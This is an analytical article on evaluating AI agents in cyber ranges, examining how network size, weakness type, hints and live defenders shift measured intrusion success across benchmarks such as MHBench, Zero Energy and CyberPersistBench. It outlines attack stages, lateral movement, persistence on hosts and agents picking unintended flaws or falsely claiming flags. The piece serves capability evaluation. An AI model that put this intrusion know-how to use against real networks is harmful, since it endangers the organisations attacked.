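# How individual realism features of test networks affect AI agents' measured intrusion success

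## What is measured, and what it means for a result to be sensitive

A cyber range is an emulated network of real operating systems and services where people can safely run and measure attacks. Security teams have long trained on these ranges, and researchers have more recently begun to run AI agents on them to learn how much of an intrusion into a company's network a model could carry out on its own. An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command or tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and any division of labour among several copies) is called the scaffold.

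A range always differs from the networks it stands for. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) relied mostly on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver hunts for a hidden string (the flag) on a vulnerable server, before it started building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that it made the change because every machine in these puzzles was visible to every other, the puzzles had no serious red herrings, and hardly any of them modelled defensive monitoring. AISI's ranges fixed the layout, but in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts among the things the ranges lacked. It is largely unknown which of these gaps change an agent's measured success, and by how much.

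### One run, from start to finish

Every run begins with a starting position and a goal. The agent usually controls one machine with security-testing tools and has some connection to the target network. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges assumed initial access because attackers have many ways to get it and AISI cared more about what happens afterwards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the setup in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range as of December 2026. The agent had network access but no login credentials, and it had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research domain. The starting position affects the score. A fault in Zero Energy put the agents deeper inside the network than AISI had intended, and Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI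 will test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

The agent then works through four stages: reconnaissance (finding out which hosts and services exist), first compromise, lateral movement (going from one compromised host to another inside the network) and the goal. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks, and Incalmo, a scaffold in which the model plans and specialised programs carry out the plan. One of the networks is modelled on the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau. In that network, the agent surveyed the outward-facing part and compromised a web server, but got no further from there. It then compromised another web server, found stored login credentials on it, used them to reach the database servers, and copied the data out one database at a time. Incalmo can copy all 48 databases in 54 minutes.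 This chain of weaknesses is a planted attack path, meaning that the designers put it into the network so that an attacker could reach the goal.

A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit. Singer and colleagues allowed 75 minutes per run. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, AISI caps the run at 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Singer and colleagues saw agents capture a single asset and stop, although other paths were open. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source attack frameworks and found that 8 reported a false flag on at least one challenge, for instance by mistaking a similar-looking string for the real flag. So a run may fall short because the network was too hard for the agent, because the agent ran out of time or tokens, or because it wrongly thought it had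 finished. AISI adds that knowing where an agent stalled is not enough to tell whether it lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

Scoring is easy when the goal is a string or a file, since a program can check for an exact match. But a yes-or-no score doesn't record what happened along the way, so designers often add checkpoints. The Last Ones has 32 steps in 9 milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

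### The same runs, five different scores

In an invented example, a range has four critical assets (files, credentials or hosts whose capture counts as success), a planted path of 20 steps and a ten-hour limit. One agent attacks it five times.

| Run | Assets captured | Steps completed | Time to first asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14 | 2 hours |
| 2 | none | 10 | never |
| 3 | none | 10 | never |
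| 4 | A, B, C | 18 | 6 hours |
| 5 | none | 9 | never |

Did the agent succeed in at least one run? Yes, so on that measure the range counts as beaten. Its success rate per run is 40% if one asset is enough, and 0% if success means all four. The share of assets captured is 75% if one pools the five runs, but an average run yields only 20%. The agent completed 12.2 steps on average, or 61% of the path. Time to first asset has a median of 4 hours among the successful runs; over all five runs the median lies somewhere beyond the ten-hour limit, because most runs never got there. (All of these are own calculations on invented data.)

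Suppose that a defender joins the network, stops run 1 before it reaches asset A, and changes nothing else. The success rate per run falls from 40% to 20%, but success in at least one run stays at "yes" and the pooled share of assets stays at 75%. Someone who reported only the last two measures would conclude that the defender made no difference.

Success in at least one of *k* attempts, which researchers call pass@k, has this problem in general. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. When *p* falls from 60% to 40%, that chance falls only from 99% to 92% (own calculation). Pass@k is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can retry without penalty, but it is poor at detecting the effect of a change in the network.

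Published results differ by measure as much as the invented ones do. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo five times on each of their 40 networks. It captured at least one asset in at least one run on 37 networks, and in all five runs on 28. On 9 networks, it captured every asset when the five runs were combined. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps per attempt. Two agents can also score the same on one measure and differently on another. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can establish a lasting foothold on machines they have entered, and 65 of its tasks involve several hosts. The models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-pro each carried out the installation on at least one host in 67.7% of these tasks, but on all the hosts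 in 33.8% and 23.1% respectively.

The success rate per run is the best default for comparing networks. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't depend on how many attempts the researchers could run. A count of steps depends on how the designers divided the attack path, and a network without a planted path has no fixed list of steps to count.

### The realism dimensions

A realism dimension is a feature of a range that can resemble real networks more or less closely. Five dimensions cover most of what researchers have varied or wanted to vary.

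| Dimension | What changes | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Size and layout | A few hosts that all see each other, or many hosts in separate segments | Each extra host to survey or cross is another chance to get lost |
| Type of weakness | Published flaws on a planted path, or flaws that nobody put there | An agent may remember a published flaw but must discover an unknown one |
| Hardening | Loose default settings, or strict ones with automatic endpoint protection on the hosts | Strict settings close the easy routes, and protection software blocks familiar tools |
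| Live defence | Nobody watching, or a person or AI agent who responds during the attack | A defender can undo progress and punish noisy behaviour |
| Background activity | An idle network, or one with users, harmless hosts and decoys | Irrelevant activity costs the agent time and attention, though it may also give cover |

The table leaves out the model, its scaffold and its budget because they are part of the attacker. They also affect the success rate, so any comparison has to hold them constant.

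### Sensitivity

Write $p(d, r)$ for the probability that a run succeeds when the dimension of interest has setting $d$ and everything else (the other dimensions, the model, the scaffold, the budget) has setting $r$. The sensitivity to that dimension, given $r$, is the difference between two settings:

$$p(d_1, r) - p(d_0, r)$$

One such difference holds only for one particular network and one particular agent. To say something about the dimension in general, one takes the difference at each of several settings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and averages:

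$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,p(d_1, r_i) - p(d_0, r_i)\,\right]$$

The average gives every $r_i$ the same weight. Settings that are much more common in real networks should probably count for more, but nobody has good data on how common each setting is.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this for live defence in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They sent an attacking agent into the same networks with and without an AI defender. On two MHBench networks, with 6 and 30 hosts, the attacker captured all the flags without a defender and none under the most effective of three defensive arrangements. This is a drop of 100 percentage points at two settings of the other features, but in the share of flags captured rather than the probability of success.

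### Confounding and interaction

Confounding means that two or more things change together, so their effects can't be told apart. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol consistently takes over AISI's simulated corporate network. The same model failed in every attempt at Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). But in building this new range, AISI left out the planted path, tightened the configuration, added endpoint protection and set a different goal, so we can't tell from the two results how much each change contributed to the drop in success.

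The comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is much cleaner because the network stays the same, but some confounding remains. Their defender agents harden the machines as well as watching for the intruder and responding, so when an attacker captures nothing, either the response or the hardening may have stopped it.

An interaction occurs when the effect of one dimension depends on the setting of another, or on the agent. This is a different problem, and better data on a single network won't remove it. Suppose a live defender cuts success from 80% to 30% on a small flat network and from 40% to 30% on a large segmented one. The sensitivity to live defence is −50 points on the small network and −10 on the large one, so the average of −30 doesn't describe either network.

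Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw something like this when they used a smaller model as the defender. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took no hosts, compared with all 16 when the network was undefended. In an enterprise scenario, it took 11 of 13 hosts, the same as with no defender. The researchers credit the result in the military scenario to hardening that the network already had, which would make this an interaction between live defence and hardening. That's plausible, but the two scenarios also differ in many other ways.

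### Floors and ceilings

A success rate near 0% or 100% hardly moves when the difficulty changes. The log-odds scale shows why. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that: 0 for a success rate of 50%, about 4.6 for 99%, about −3.9 for 2%. Statisticians often assume that a given obstacle lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, whoever faces it. Take a feature that lowers them by 1.5 (own calculation):

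| Success without the feature | Success with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 18% | −32 points |
| 99% | about 96% | −3 points |
| 2% | about 0.5% | −1.5 points |

The feature lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount in all three rows. With ten runs per setting, an experimenter testing at the ceiling has a 58% chance of seeing every run succeed both with and without the feature (own calculation), and would then report no effect. Measuring in percentage points can also create an apparent interaction between the feature and the agent's strength, because the feature then seems to hurt a middling agent ten times as much as a strong one.

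Success rates on Zero Energy are at a ceiling for some agents and a floor for others. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that went to completion, as Mathur reported, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models' success rates therefore could not rise if AISI made this range somewhat easier, and Sol's could not fall if AISI made it harder. AISI had already met the ceiling on its shorter cyber tasks. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the best models came so close to 100% in May that, with the token cap removed, AISI could no longer have reliably calculated the length of task they can handle.

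Finer measures, such as completion time and steps completed, can show some of the differences that success rates miss. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but their median runs took 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. In AISI's April results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones without ever finishing it. A new obstacle could noticeably lower that average, even though the success rate is already zero.

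### What the calls for defended ranges take for granted

In 2026, two institutions concluded that ranges without defenders are no longer enough. AISI wrote in April that environments without defences would soon fail to tell the most capable models apart, and announced work on ranges with hardening, active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time response. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) called for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the American research institute RAND. They concede that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

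Both calls are based on AI agents reaching the ceiling of existing tests. The RAND researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the capture-the-flag challenges that most of their human participants had failed to solve, and it solved each of them in under an hour. AISI had just watched a model complete The Last Ones. These results are good reasons to want harder tests, but they don't show that the tests would be made harder by defence rather than by a larger network or one without a planted path. Either alternative might cost less than a skilled team of defenders.

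Well-run companies have defenders, so realism is a separate argument for including them in a test. But the claim that a test without defenders can't show how such companies would fare also depends on a guess that the outcome is sensitive to defenders. If defenders hardly changed the outcome, the cheap undefended range would already give roughly the right answer.

"Defence" also covers several features, and a range can have some without others. Zero Energy had hardened configurations and automated endpoint protection, but Help Net Security notes that no person or AI was responding to incidents. Both Astra models still succeeded in every completed run, though they started from a better position than AISI had intended.

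## Network size and layout

Adding hosts is an easy way to make a range look more like a company's network, but whether it also makes the range harder to attack depends on how the new hosts change the routes through the network. "Layout" covers at least five features, each of which can help or hinder an agent.

Every extra host gives the agent more to survey, and the results fill up its context (the text the model can consider at one time). Singer and colleagues ran ExpertPromptShell, a simple scaffold in which the model writes its own shell commands, on a 30-host network. One run reached 108 commands and 54,000 tokens, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. But extra hosts can also have weaknesses that give the agent more ways in.

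A subnet is a section of a network whose machines can reach each other directly, and a firewall usually separates it from other subnets. To move from one subnet to another, an agent has to relay its commands through a machine it already controls, and that connection can break. But a small subnet has few machines, so the agent can survey it quickly.

The length of the shortest attack path matters because the agent has to succeed at every step. If it has a 95% chance at each step, independent of the others, it completes a 5-step path 77% of the time and a 20-step path only 36% of the time. Having three independent 20-step paths raises the chance that at least one works to 74% (all three results are own calculations). This assumes that the agent tries another path after failing and that the paths don't all depend on the same weakness. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw an attacker switch paths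 in this way, entering through the second of two equivalent web servers after a defender closed the first.

Which hosts are visible also depends on the agent's position in the network. A database server may be invisible from the internet but visible from a web server, so the agent's map goes out of date each time it takes over a machine in a new part of the network. Restricted visibility can also help the agent, because it hides distractions until the agent gets near them.

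Adding a subnet usually also adds hosts, lengthens the path and hides some machines from the starting position. Readers can therefore rarely tell from a comparison between a "small" and a "large" network which of the five features caused a difference in intrusion success.

### How MHBench varies its networks

MHBench has 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts, which makes it useful for studying the effect of layout. Singer and colleagues gave ExpertPromptShell as many runs and as much time as Incalmo on each network.

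A program generated 30 of the networks. It gave each network 2 to 4 subnets, one of them external, linked the subnets at random and put 7 to 15 hosts in each. The links carry all traffic in both directions, so no firewall filters by service. The program picked 30% of the hosts outside the external subnet as goals and created an attack path to each. Each step of a path uses a randomly chosen weakness, such as a flaw in a service or a carelessly stored password. A second program confirmed that every goal has a valid path.

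The researchers designed the other 10 networks by hand, from published topologies and reports of real breaches:

| Network | Hosts | Layout and route | Critical assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax-inspired | 50 | Two web servers, one of which holds the credentials for every database | 48 |
| Enterprise A | 30 | Web servers, employee machines and databases in three subnets | 10 |
| Enterprise B | 40 | The same, with a second subnet of employee machines | 9 |
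| Industrial | 45 | Three subnets, with one host managing the critical equipment | 15 |
| Chain (two versions) | 25 | Each host holds credentials for another host | 25 |
| Star (two versions) | 25 | A single subnet in which the agent can exploit every host directly | 25 |
| Dumbbell (two versions) | 30 | 15 web servers, each with credentials for a different database | 15 |

In this collection, layout doesn't vary independently of weaknesses and goals. The generator draws features at random, so it doesn't tend to put harder weaknesses in larger networks. But it holds nothing constant, so two networks with different numbers of subnets will usually also differ in their links, weaknesses and goals. The way the networks are built also makes some features increase together. A network with more internal hosts has more goals, and capturing any one of them counts as success. A longer path has more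 weaknesses, so it is more likely to include one the agent can't exploit.

The hand-designed networks include three pairs, but the networks in each pair have the same layout and differ in their weaknesses. In the second version, the agent also has to gain higher privileges. The chain and the star come closest to a comparison of layout alone, since they have the same number of hosts and databases but very different routes. However, the agent moves along the chain with stored credentials and attacks the star through flaws in services, so a difference in results could come from the type of weakness.

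The agent's goals also complicate the comparison between hand-designed and generated networks. Singer and colleagues count 10 networks in which the agent has to copy data and 30 in which it has to gain root access (full control of a host). Nine of the ten hand-designed networks have the data goal, so only one generated network does. If these counts are right, comparing the two groups largely means comparing copying data with gaining root access.

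Even path length is hard to determine. The researchers report that a successful attack takes 5 to 104 tasks, but they count 246 in their appendix for the Equifax-inspired network, so the length evidently depends on how a task is defined.

### Results by network

The effect of layout is hard to see in the success counts because both systems scored near the limits. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of 40 networks, and ExpertPromptShell, using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4), succeeded on only 3. The share of assets captured varies more. Over five runs, Incalmo collected at least half of the assets on 21 networks, while ExpertPromptShell never collected more than 24% on any network.

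On the ten hand-designed networks, ExpertPromptShell made progress on only two. It copied data from one database server in the Equifax-inspired network and some of the data in the basic chain, but got nothing from the star, where every host was one step away. The chain result doesn't show that long paths are easy, because every host in the chain holds data and a single hop counts as a success. Singer and colleagues point out that the agent relied on remote logins, which were enough for the chain, but firewalls blocked them in most of the other networks. The difference therefore probably depends more on the weaknesses and firewalls in each network than on its shape.

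The researchers link only one layout feature to failure. On the three networks where Incalmo captured nothing, the agent needed to scan from outside to find vulnerable web servers and from inside to find, for example, a vulnerable database management server. They write that the system seems not to understand that scans from different places can give different results.

That diagnosis is plausible, but the researchers made it after seeing the failures, and they don't report how many of the 37 solved networks also needed both scans. If none did, the requirement perfectly separates the failures from the successes. If 20 of the 40 networks needed both, all three failures would fall among those 20 by chance about 12% of the time (own calculation). The researchers also expect a better map of subnets and access rules inside Incalmo to fix the problem. If they are right, the effect of restricted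 visibility depends on the scaffold, and another agent might not show it.

### Size or the time limit?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight undefended MHBench scenarios, including some smaller than the original 40, with a 60-minute limit. It captured 67 of 164 flags (41%), including every flag in the four small and medium scenarios, but only 8 of 25 in the star and 20 of 30 in Enterprise A. A smaller model, alias2-mini, captured no flags in any scenario, so its results can't show an effect of network size.

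The 41% figure understates the attacker's success on most of these networks. By subtraction, the two remaining scenarios held at least 70 of the flags, so they weigh heavily in the total. Averaging the eight capture rates instead gives at least 62% (own calculations). Either way, the success rate drops as the networks grow, but the time limit stayed at an hour, which allows 10 minutes per flag in a scenario with 6 flags and 2 minutes per flag in one with 30.

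In Enterprise A, the attacker compromised all 10 web servers and then all 10 employee machines, but it missed the last 10 flags because it never found the service that would have let it cross into the database subnet. According to the paper's text, it captured all 20 of its flags within 22 minutes, but the table lists 22 minutes as the time of the first flag. If the text is right, the attacker had more than half an hour left and time was probably not the obstacle, whereas if the table is right, it may have run out of time. Either way, it still had to find the link between the two subnets, and having fewer employee machines would not have revealed that link.

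In their original scoring, Singer and colleagues set the data on the 10 databases as the goal of Enterprise A. The attacker that captured 67% of the flags reached none of those databases, so it failed completely by that standard.

The star has no subnets to cross, so depth can't explain why the attacker stopped at 8 flags. It may have still been working through the hosts one by one when the hour ended, or the other 17 hosts may have had weaknesses it couldn't exploit. Running the same network for several hours would distinguish these explanations, because the flag count would keep rising only if time had been the limit.

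Longer runs on other networks suggest that time isn't the only factor. The same researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two labs from Hack The Box, a security training company. It captured all 5 flags on a two-machine lab in 77 minutes. On Dante, a lab with 15 machines in several segments, its best run captured 8 of 27 flags in more than eight hours, although eight of the ten runs ended early for technical reasons. Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags on Dante in about the same time. The two labs have little in common apart from their supplier, so the difference in results doesn't show how much size matters.

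### Several targets behind one entry point

The 65 multi-host tasks in *CyberPersistBench* have a more controlled structure. The agent starts on one host and has to install a lasting foothold on others, which sit behind restricted network segments. It has to reach them through a management interface or a relay, use credentials that expire or work only once, and adapt the installation to each host. A task counts as solved if every target keeps its foothold in at least one of three attempts.

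All five agents did worse on these tasks than on the benchmark's 203 single-host tasks with the same scaffold. The last column shows the expected result if a multi-host task only required succeeding on two independent hosts.

| Agent | Single-host tasks | Multi-host tasks | Single-host rate squared (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 29.2% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 18.5% | 16% |
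| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 37.9% | 16.9% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.6% | 10.8% | 8% |

Every agent did better than the square of its single-host rate. Tasks that vary in difficulty would produce this pattern, because a mechanism that is easy to install on one host is usually easy to install on the next. Having to succeed more than once could explain the whole drop, even if crossing between hosts isn't especially hard for agents. This is only a rough check, because the two sets contain different tasks.

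Which agent does best seems to depend on the kind of path. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 solved almost the same number of the 65 tasks, 19 and 18. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better on tasks where the agent works through a central control system that configures other machines, solving 40.0% to GLM-5.2's 22.5%. GLM-5.2 did better on tasks where the agent has to pass along a chain of relays, solving 46.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3%.

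These percentages are consistent only with group sizes of 40 control-system tasks and 15 relay tasks, so the relay result is a difference between 2 and 7 tasks out of 15. If the type of path made no difference to which agent was better, a reversal this large would appear in roughly 1 comparison in 70 (own calculations, treating the tasks as independent). But *CyberPersistBench* singles out this pair after the fact from the ten possible pairs among five agents, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. If the reversal holds up, which agent does better depends on the path structure, and a ranking of agents from a range with only one kind of path could be misleading.

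### A 46-host exercise network

In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried two existing tools on the office side of CIDeX 2025, a large cyber defence exercise whose network was not built for testing AI agents. The office side has 11 servers, 30 Windows client machines and 5 network appliances. It branches like a tree into four compartments: an outward-facing zone, an intranet, user machines and administrators' machines. They ran Cochise, a tool for attacking networks with several hosts, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Technical faults ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours.

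Both tools surveyed the network, but neither got as far as lateral movement. Cochise did not compromise a first host in any run. OpenHands broke in every time but lost its connection eight times in total. After each loss, it repeated the same break-in instead of setting up a more stable connection.

The number of hosts doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. Tung and colleagues report that both tools kept track of what they had learned during the survey, unlike the older systems whose overloaded contexts worried Singer and colleagues. Cochise stopped before the depth of the network could matter. It concentrated on unpromising flaws in one web server instead of looking for openings on other hosts, so it gained nothing from having several possible ways in. OpenHands scanned only one internal subnet, whereas a skilled tester would also have tried the other common address ranges. That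 resembles the failure on the three unsolved MHBench networks, although unstable connections were the more immediate obstacle.

Six runs on one network can't establish much more. An agent with a true success rate of 63% would fail three runs out of three 5% of the time (own calculation). The technical faults may also have ended runs while the agent was still making progress.

### Host count against path structure

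Several of the available timings show faster attacks on larger networks, which suggests that host count is not the most important factor. Opus 4.6 captured its first flag after 29 minutes in a 6-host scenario and, according to the table in the paper, after 22 minutes in the 30-host Enterprise A. Incalmo took 12 to 18 minutes to gain root access to all 15 critical hosts in the 45-host industrial network, compared with 54 minutes for the databases in the 50-host Equifax-inspired network. The number of targets and what the agent had to do with them explain that difference better than the five extra hosts do.

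In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker took over an undefended enterprise network of about 20 hosts in 4 hours and 11 minutes. A military scenario with only about 15 hosts took roughly 48 hours, spread over several sessions. The researchers attribute the difference to the layout, because the military scenario contained two organisations with separate login systems and the attacker needed a separate route into each. The turning point came when it cracked one administrator's password and gained access to six more hosts at once. However, the military network also had stronger passwords and limits on repeated login attempts, so the extra time can't be attributed to layout alone.

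Very large networks may offer an attacker more openings. The same paper cites ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system that outperformed 9 of 10 human participants on a university network of about 8,000 hosts. The humans faced the same network, so the result shows little about how network size affected absolute success, but it suggests that thousands of hosts alone do not stop an agent.

Adding hosts clearly creates more work when an agent has to capture every host before a deadline. There is no good evidence that host count has much other effect, at least between about 20 and 50 hosts. The evidence that path structure affects success is stronger, though still indirect. In MHBench, Enterprise A and the CIDeX network, agents with different scaffolds failed to find what they could have seen from a new position. Nobody has yet varied path structure while keeping the hosts, weaknesses, goal and time limit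 the same, so the size of its effect is unknown.

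## The type of weakness, and what the agent is told about it

The chance that an attack path includes a weakness the agent can't exploit depends on the kinds of weakness in the network and on how much the researchers tell the agent about them. Researchers can vary each independently, so they count as separate dimensions.

### Four kinds of weakness

| Kind | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
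| Published software flaw | A web server still running a version with a known fault | Recognise the version, recall or look up the flaw, and make an attack work |
| Misconfiguration | A service that gives ordinary users an administrator's powers | Search for one harmful setting among many harmless ones |
| Reused or default credentials | An administrator's password in a file on another machine | Search for the password and work out where else it opens a door |
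| Flaw unknown to anyone | A programming error the vendor hasn't found | Do original research on the software |

Most published flaws are listed in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Security researchers call a flaw a one-day if it is public but the target system still lacks the fix, and a zero-day if the vendor doesn't know about it yet.

An agent that recalls a published flaw often still can't exploit it. Peng and colleagues found that in about 57% of runs on a task with a known CVE, the agent named the right flaw but failed to build a working attack. Credentials are easier to use because a password works without attack code. Both of the hand-designed MHBench networks on which ExpertPromptShell made progress had stored credentials on the route. Default credentials also determined the outcome of one of the defended scenarios that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues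 ran.

Unknown flaws take much longer to find and exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model needed 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and turn them into a first working attack, and up to 12 hours for an operating-system kernel. The model had the source code and could use up to 64 subagents. In a range with a time limit of an hour or so, a host whose only weakness is an unknown flaw is probably as secure as a host with no weakness.

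Whether a flaw is familiar also depends on the agent. If a vendor discloses a flaw after a model's training cutoff, the model's training data won't include it, but an agent with internet access may be able to look it up. A later model's training data may include the flaw, so an unchanged range can get easier over time.

The type of weakness may matter less once an agent has found it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a small model that exploited 52% of specific published flaws and 55% of weaknesses for which it had only the general class and location. Its overall rate was 44%, lower than both, so the figures must either count different things or leave out types on which it did worse. In two thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code, which would hurt it equally on both types.

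### Telling the agent about the flaw

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 five attempts to exploit each of 15 flaws in websites, container software and Python packages. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one attempt when it was given the published description of the flaw, but only one (7%) when it was not.

The researchers concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. This could mean that a description helps even after the agent has found the flaw, but it could also be chance. GPT-4 may have found each flaw in only one of its five attempts at that case, and even with the description only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, five attempts would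 produce at most one success about a third of the time (own calculation).

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 40 web applications with critical flaws, using three scaffolds and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Agents exploited up to 13% of the applications without a description of the flaw and up to 25% with one, again counting the best of five attempts. *PenForge* (2026) reports that a newer scaffold, which creates specialist agents as needed, reached 30% without any description. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using CVE-Bench because its models' scores had reached the ceiling.

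Two newer experiments are more useful for judging current agents. *AgentXploit* (2026) tested a system on 72 flaws in software for AI agents. The system exploited 88.0% of them when given a correct description of the flaw and 59.3% when it had to find the flaw itself. Its flaw-finding component, measured on its own, succeeded 71.8% of the time. Multiplying 71.8% by 88.0% gives 63% (own calculation), close to the actual 59.3%, so most of the drop seems to come from failing to find the flaws.

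In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on 8 networks with 156 internal hosts. They defined three levels of information. For web applications, the first level gives the agent only the address, the second adds the vulnerable pages, and the third adds the type of flaw on each page. For networks, the first level gives only the entry point, the second adds the layout, and the third adds specific flaws and hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on both kinds of task, and more concrete hints raised its scores considerably.

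| Experiment | Without the information | With it | Gain in log-odds (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4, best of five | 7% | 87% | 4.5 |
| CVE-Bench, GPT-4o, best of five | 13% | 25% | 0.8 |
| *AgentXploit* | 59.3% | 88.0% | 1.6 |
| AgentCyberRange, web applications, GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 0.9 |
| AgentCyberRange, networks, GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% | 0.6 |

The 2024 gain of 4.5 is the outlier, and the real gain may have been much smaller, because one success in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 32% (own calculation, 95% interval). The 2026 gains of 0.6 to 1.6 are still large, since they would raise an agent's success rate from 50% to between 65% and 83% (own calculation). On the networks, however, the gain combines the benefits of knowing the layout and knowing the flaws.

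It is hard to say which level of information is most realistic. Real attackers can read every published description of a flaw, but nobody tells them which flaw is on which machine. A test that supplies the right description makes it too easy to match flaw to machine, while a test that provides neither a description nor internet access withholds information any attacker could look up.

### When the agent finds another way in

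More information doesn't always help. AutoGPT, one of the scaffolds in CVE-Bench, did better without the vulnerability descriptions. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that without them it sometimes discovered easier flaws than the published one. In a payroll application, for example, it got in through the login form, although the published flaw was on a different page. This counted as a success because CVE-Bench accepts any of eight kinds of damage.

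Irrelevant information can make agents perform worse. When Peng and colleagues removed the built-in libraries of security knowledge from six attack frameworks, three scored markedly higher, one of them rising from 42 to 57. The libraries had often supplied material that didn't match the target, which led the agents to try the wrong kind of attack.

Stronger models also sometimes exploit a different flaw from the one they were given. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents 898 real flaws, each with a description and an input that triggers it. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and used the intended flaw for 120 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended flaw for 157. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually noticed a more useful one nearby. In some cases, it decided that the given flaw was a dead end and looked for another.

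The type of weakness is difficult to vary in a range because the agent may not need the planted flaw. Designers may then replace an easy flaw with a hard one and see no change in the success rate. They can detect this only if they record which weakness the agent used. Wang and colleagues do so with a second AI agent that reads the log of each successful run. Their benchmark also lets researchers withhold the description, the triggering input and the vendor's fix one at a time, so it could show which piece of information helps the agent most.

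### Familiar flaws

If a model has read about a flaw during training, a test of exploitation partly becomes a test of memory. Two results from OpenAI suggest how much this matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of older flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on OpenAI's own version, which uses flaws from June to August 2026 that were disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the older flaws and 5.5% on the newer ones, though OpenAI notes that the second score rises to 11.5% when the model runs into fewer turn limits.

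The 61-point gap for Astra isn't a measure of familiarity, because several other things changed along with the age of the flaws:

- **Scoring.** ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw. The newer set counts only full success, in the form of running the attacker's own code. A score of 39.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of its 20 flaws, so it is presumably an average over repeated attempts. Taking the best of five attempts could raise 39% to as much as 92% (own calculation), so the scoring alone could explain a large part of the gap.
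- **Targets.** The newer set includes attacks on official Chrome releases. ExploitBench keeps many of the engine's protections but doesn't use a full production browser.
- **Feasibility.** OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not allow full success at all.

All three differences make the newer set look harder, so the effect of familiarity is probably much smaller than 61 points, though unlikely to be zero. OpenAI thinks that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the ExploitBench score, and describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. Astra can also do well on unfamiliar material. It solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks, which involve working out the logic of privately written programs that no model should have seen.

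The 2024 experiment allows a cleaner comparison, since the scoring was the same for old and new flaws. GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended and, by subtraction, all 4 of the older ones. But two failures distributed at random among the 15 flaws would both fall on newer ones 52% of the time (own calculations). The agent could also search the web, so the newer flaws weren't necessarily unfamiliar.

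### Tasks without a planted flaw

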